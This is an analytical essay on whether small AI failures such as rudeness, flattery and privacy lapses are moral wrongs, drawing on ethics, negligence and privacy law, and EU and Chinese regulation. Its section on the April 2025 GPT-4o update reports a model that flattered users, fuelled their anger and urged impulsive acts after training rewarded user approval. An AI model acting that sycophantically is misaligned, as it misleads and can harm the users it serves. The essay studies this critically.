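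Another argument is that moral language loses its force when people apply it to trifles. If people call every needless refusal a wrong, the word conveys little when they use it for a chatbot that encourages a suicide. A product team that received 10,000 reports of "ethical violations" a week would probably stop reading them. *The Etiquette of Equality* discusses a similar worry about disputes over symbolic slights to members of subordinated groups. It argues that shared rules about such slights can help people express morally appropriate attitudes, but that the rules also have problems that should make us ambivalent about their growing importance. Still, a minor failure can be a moral fault even if it doesn't justify a strong complaint, just as a ten-cent debt is still owed even though nobody should go to court over it.

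### What manners express

In *Appearing Respectful*, Buss (1999) argues that manners are part of morality. Philosophers generally agree that we respect other people by letting their interests and goals limit what we do. Buss calls this indirect acknowledgement of their dignity and thinks we also owe them direct acknowledgement, which only courtesy can provide.

Buss asks us to imagine a community in which everyone obeys Kant's Categorical Imperative, and so leaves everyone else free to choose and pursue their own ends. Someone there could still examine her fingernails whenever you tried to talk to her. She would be implying that your feelings don't matter, even though she wouldn't be stopping you from doing anything. Buss also argues that a researcher who has read all of an expert's papers still fails to acknowledge her expertise if he interrupts her and rolls his eyes.

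A customer service assistant could fail in the same way if it corrected a bill within a minute but talked to the caller as if she were stupid. If the severity weight covers only lost time, the call counts as a success.

Buss accepts that we may have to be rude to save a life, and she would settle such conflicts with whatever test we use for competing rights. But she writes that there are probably many occasions when we ought to break a promise, trespass on somebody's property or even cause minor physical pain to avoid hurting someone's feelings. This places rudeness among broken promises and small pains, which are far less serious than deaths. Her argument therefore gives designers a reason to take discourtesy seriously, but it lends very little support to the nuisance claim.

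Whether this applies to machines is less clear, because Buss describes one person acknowledging another. Calhoun (2000), in *The Virtue of Civility*, seems to offer a way round this problem by defining civility as the display of respect, tolerance or considerateness through signs that a society shares. Love (2017), in *Civility*, quotes her remark that a person's action "may display disrespect even if he does not intend to do so". If disrespect doesn't require a bad intention, a machine's lack of ill will is no defence. A robot that barks "Move" at a wheelchair user uses the same signs as a rude man.

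However, Calhoun's account works better for the company that sells the robot than for the robot, because it concerns people who convey moral attitudes, and a machine may have none to convey. A parrot's insult reveals nothing about what it thinks of visitors, but an owner who keeps the parrot by the front door, knowing what it will say, shows them disrespect.

Love objects that Calhoun leaves no room for intentions. He imagines Mina, who lives in a dictatorship where guests must bless the dictator when they enter a house. She can't do this in good conscience, so she bows to her hosts and thanks them instead. The shared code counts this as disrespect, though she meant to show respect, and Love thinks she should be able to explain herself. A chatbot can also break a custom, for example by calling strangers by their first names in a country where this is insulting. Its maker can explain that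 nobody meant any offence, but that is much less convincing if the chatbot still does it a year later, after thousands of customers have complained.

### The machine's conduct and its maker's

*Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022) argues that voice assistants behave socially enough for people to see them as respectful or disrespectful. It compares them with the New York planner Robert Moses's low bridges, which the political theorist Langdon Winner made famous as an example of politics built into an object. In Winner's account, buses could not pass under the bridges, which kept out people without cars. Others have disputed the history, but the example still separates an object from the attitudes of its designers. Any disrespect came from the people who chose the bridges' height, since a bridge cannot hold an attitude towards anyone.

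*Respectful Things* (2026) assumes only that "machines should treat people like people" and leaves aside whether a machine can be guilty, a question designers don't need to settle. If a robot falls short of this standard because of a problem nobody could have foreseen, its maker may not be at fault. A maker that skipped the tests can be at fault even if the robot happens to behave well.

Repetition matters morally here because it gives the maker knowledge. A waiter who snaps at one customer may have had a bad day, but a company with records of the same fault every day for a year has decided to leave it in place, or has decided not to look. American negligence law has a well-known test for such decisions, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its mooring. The owner is careless if

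B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. For a recurring minor failure, P × L is the expected harm that the precaution would prevent. If a repair costs $200,000 and would prevent 5 million failures a year, each worth the ten cents that the FCC assumed for a scam call, then leaving the fault in place costs other people $500,000 a year to save the company $200,000 once.

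A company that fails this test may only be inefficient. Its reason for leaving the fault is a better guide to whether it has wronged anybody. If the same engineers are busy repairing a fault that injures people, the delay shows no contempt for those who suffer the smaller one. If customers knew about the fault and bought the robot because it was cheap, they have accepted it. But Buss says that someone who is rude because she is indifferent to showing respect ought to have a troubled conscience, and this judgment seems to apply to the company if it left the fault because it didn't care how the robot treats people.

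She also explains that a polite script can't replace a repair, because courtesy is empty when you are visibly harming the other person's serious interests. If a robot says "excuse me" every morning while it blocks the same wheelchair ramp, the phrase soon becomes meaningless.

The wheelchair user's case also shows that customers' freedom to leave does little to protect anyone else. She didn't buy the robot, so she has no subscription to cancel. Neither does a dinner guest recorded by the host's household robot. When a fault mainly affects bystanders, a company could have excellent customer ratings and no commercial reason to fix it.

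### What people treat as moral

Most people seem to apply moral ideas often in daily life. For a 2014 study in *Science*, the psychologist Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues messaged 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. They asked whether each person had done, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Participants reported at least one in about 29 per cent of 13,240 responses.

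Events that common can't all be serious. But the figure includes good acts as well as bad ones, and acts that people had only heard about, perhaps in the news. The question may also have encouraged people to describe as a moral matter what they would otherwise have called kind or annoying. Shank and Gott's study has the same limitation.

To study how people distinguish moral rules from conventions, Elliot Turiel and other psychologists asked children whether an act would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it. Children typically said that hitting would still be wrong, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine. Bad manners look like breaches of convention by this test, but the philosopher Shaun Nichols found in 2002 that people tended to think disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as spitting into a glass of water at dinner before drinking from it, were wrong even if the host didn't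 mind. A strong emotional reaction can apparently make a rule of etiquette seem more than conventional.

One could sort minor failures by AI systems by asking whether people would still object if the rules allowed the behavior. Many people might accept a chatbot's bluntness if its instructions allowed it, but still object to a smart speaker reading out a guest's medical messages, even if its settings allowed it.

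Direct evidence about rude machines is limited. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) found that people rated a robot being rude to a human more negatively than a human being rude to a robot. Seventeen participants objected, wholly or partly, to a robot being rude even to a rude human. One wrote that robots have no feelings "and should therefore not be rude even if a human is". On this view, a robot's lack of feelings makes its rudeness less excusable, because a waiter hurt by a customer's insult has some excuse for answering back and a robot doesn't. Six participants found the robot's rudeness acceptable or understandable, some because they thought nobody should treat a robot as a slave. The study didn't compare a rude robot with an equally rude human waiter, so it can't show whether people blame the robot or the waiter more.

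In eight studies published in 2023, the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women in hiring than when a person did, because they thought the algorithm was less likely to have a prejudiced motive. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible. If this carries over to much smaller faults, a company could escape some blame by giving unpleasant tasks to a machine, even though the company chose the machine and can read its records.

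### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, shows how the choice of label affects whether a company releases a product. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

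According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI said this raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but gave no estimate of how many people the update had harmed.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added scores based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so these ratings probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

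The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks:

- Automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of the model's personality, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. A well-meaning person who gets bad encouragement doesn't fit that description.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
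- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and the good results from users. It relied on the users' results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release was reasonable if quality means only customer satisfaction, since customers had tried the product and liked it. But they were unlikely to notice the fault, because flattery is pleasant. A company could define quality more broadly, as whether people are better off a month later. It would have needed a slower test to measure that, but it could still have described the fault without using moral terms.

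OpenAI's description of the problem changed within days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous," blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and acknowledged that such answers could cause distress. It promised changes to training and tests, and more control for users, who would be able to choose from several default personalities. More choice is a typical remedy for a product that doesn't suit everyone, but someone who enjoys flattery might choose a flattering personality.

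In its longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said it would now treat hallucination (confident false statements), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy.

Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, welcomed OpenAI's account and compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". Calling the fault a bug treats it as a problem of product quality, which engineers can examine thoroughly without deciding whether anybody is to blame. OpenAI's new rule groups personality with safety, which is neither a quality framing nor a moral one. The reasons it gives concern harm to users, and it doesn't say that flattery disrespects them. But its practical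 effect resembles what a moral framing would require, because users' approval is no longer enough to make a model's personality acceptable.

### Where the law draws the line

Courts have long refused to deal with trifles, under the maxim *de minimis non curat lex*. In American nuisance law, neighbours generally have to show that noise, smoke or a similar disturbance significantly harms their use of their land, judged by how a normal person would react. Many courts then weigh the harm against the usefulness of whatever causes it.

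In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbours of a cement plant in New York State sued over dirt, smoke and vibration. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, and the trial court put the permanent damage to the neighbours at $185,000. New York's highest court let the plant keep running if its owner paid them. The plant's benefits to others counted as a reason not to close it, but the owner still had to compensate the neighbours.

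For a privacy lapse, the kind of harm can matter more than its size. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose misleading reports were sent to businesses could sue in federal court over the agency's careless procedures. The other 6,332 could not, because their false alerts had stayed in the agency's files. The court compared those alerts to a defamatory letter that never leaves a desk drawer. An intangible harm can support a federal suit if it closely resembles one that courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to a reputation. By similar reasoning, owners of a vacuum with an insecure camera might struggle to sue in federal court if nobody had ever watched them.

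The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove criticised this approach in *Privacy Harms* (2022). They argue that many privacy violations do little harm to each person but much in total, and that courts which look only at one person's loss let companies continue. In their view, courts should require proof of harm in lawsuits meant to compensate somebody, but not in those meant to deter violations.

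American law on unwanted calls already works partly this way. A person who receives certain illegal automated calls or texts can claim $500 for each one, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that a single unwanted text is enough to bring a case. That is 5,000 times the FCC's ten cents and far more than is needed to compensate the recipient, but it may still be too little to deter callers. If fewer than 1 in 5,000 recipients claim the money, the caller pays less than ten cents a call on average.

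The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software and AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to their mental health, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. Its introductory text says that purely financial losses, privacy infringements and discrimination don't create liability by themselves. People could therefore claim for a diagnosed illness if they can show that a defect in a flattering chatbot caused it, but not for an ordinary quarrel that the chatbot caused.

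Other EU laws can cover some of what the directive leaves out. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a claim by an Austrian whose national postal service had guessed his political sympathies without his consent. It held that people can claim compensation for non-material damage under data protection law however minor the damage is, but they must show some damage beyond the breach itself.

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Xinhua's report, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), lists the main requirements. A robot would have to identify itself as a robot the whole time it is switched on, protect privacy automatically in private settings, and get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. Its maker would have to limit excessive emotional companionship and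 provide a single control that turns off the emotional mode, and would be barred from inducing emotional dependence in users.

None of this is law yet. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) reports that the ministry asked for comments by 9 December on whether to begin the standard, and that drafting may take 18 months. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) also describes it as a proposal to develop a standard. The ministry announced it with eight other planned standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety, so manufacturers would have to design against emotional dependence as they do against electric shocks.

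The reported requirements deal with attachment, privacy and deception, and they don't mention curtness or wasted time. That distinction is sensible if, as the longer chatbot trials suggest, people get used to an unfriendly tone but not to a machine that changes what they expect from friends. Separate guidelines from China's science ministry go further by discouraging developers from designing robots to maximise the time people spend with them, according to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026). N1 notes that those guidelines are not a mandatory product standard.

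### What the label changes

A company and its customers can decide how much discourtesy to accept if it is only a matter of product quality, but if it wrongs people, those people should have some say, including those who never bought the product. Whether a public standard gives them that say depends on who writes it. According to N1, the robot makers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are among the main drafters of the Chinese ethics standard. Eastern Eye reports that UBTECH has also launched humanoid companions that can reproduce and recognise more than 20 emotional expressions and states, with premium versions priced at about $137,000. The company knows a great deal about emotional robots, but it would lose money if the limits on companionship were strict.

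Whether a failure counts as a moral fault or as poor quality also affects whether benefits to other people can make up for it. Suppose a chatbot's new teasing tone makes 99 users slightly happier, by one point each on some scale, and humiliates the hundredth, who loses 50 points. The average user gains about half a point, so a company that looks only at average satisfaction would release the chatbot. If the humiliation is a wrong, the company can't simply offset it with other people's amusement. Limited aggregation leads to the same conclusion, because anyone would have a duty to give up a slightly funnier chatbot to spare someone else a humiliation. A small wrong can outweigh other people's trivial pleasures and still be far less serious than a death.

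A dissatisfied customer can expect a repair or her money back. Someone the company has wronged is also owed at least an honest explanation and a change in behaviour. OpenAI restored the old model, explained its decision in detail and changed its release process. It offered nothing to individual users who might have acted on the model's advice, and it would have had trouble finding them. A bystander whose way is blocked by a robot on the pavement can't get a refund because she never paid. An automatic "sorry" from the robot isn't an apology from the people who left the fault in place, and reading a personal letter about each blocked pavement would take her longer than the delay itself. For faults that small, the company probably owes people only the removal of the cause and a public explanation of what went wrong.

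Calling a failure a moral fault should not automatically raise its severity weight. When people rate in a survey how bad it is to be belittled by a machine, their ratings already include the insult, so an extra penalty for disrespect would count it twice. But some wrongs do no harm that a survey could detect. A company employee who secretly watches a family through their robot's camera and never tells anyone has plainly wronged them, but may add nothing to total expected harm.
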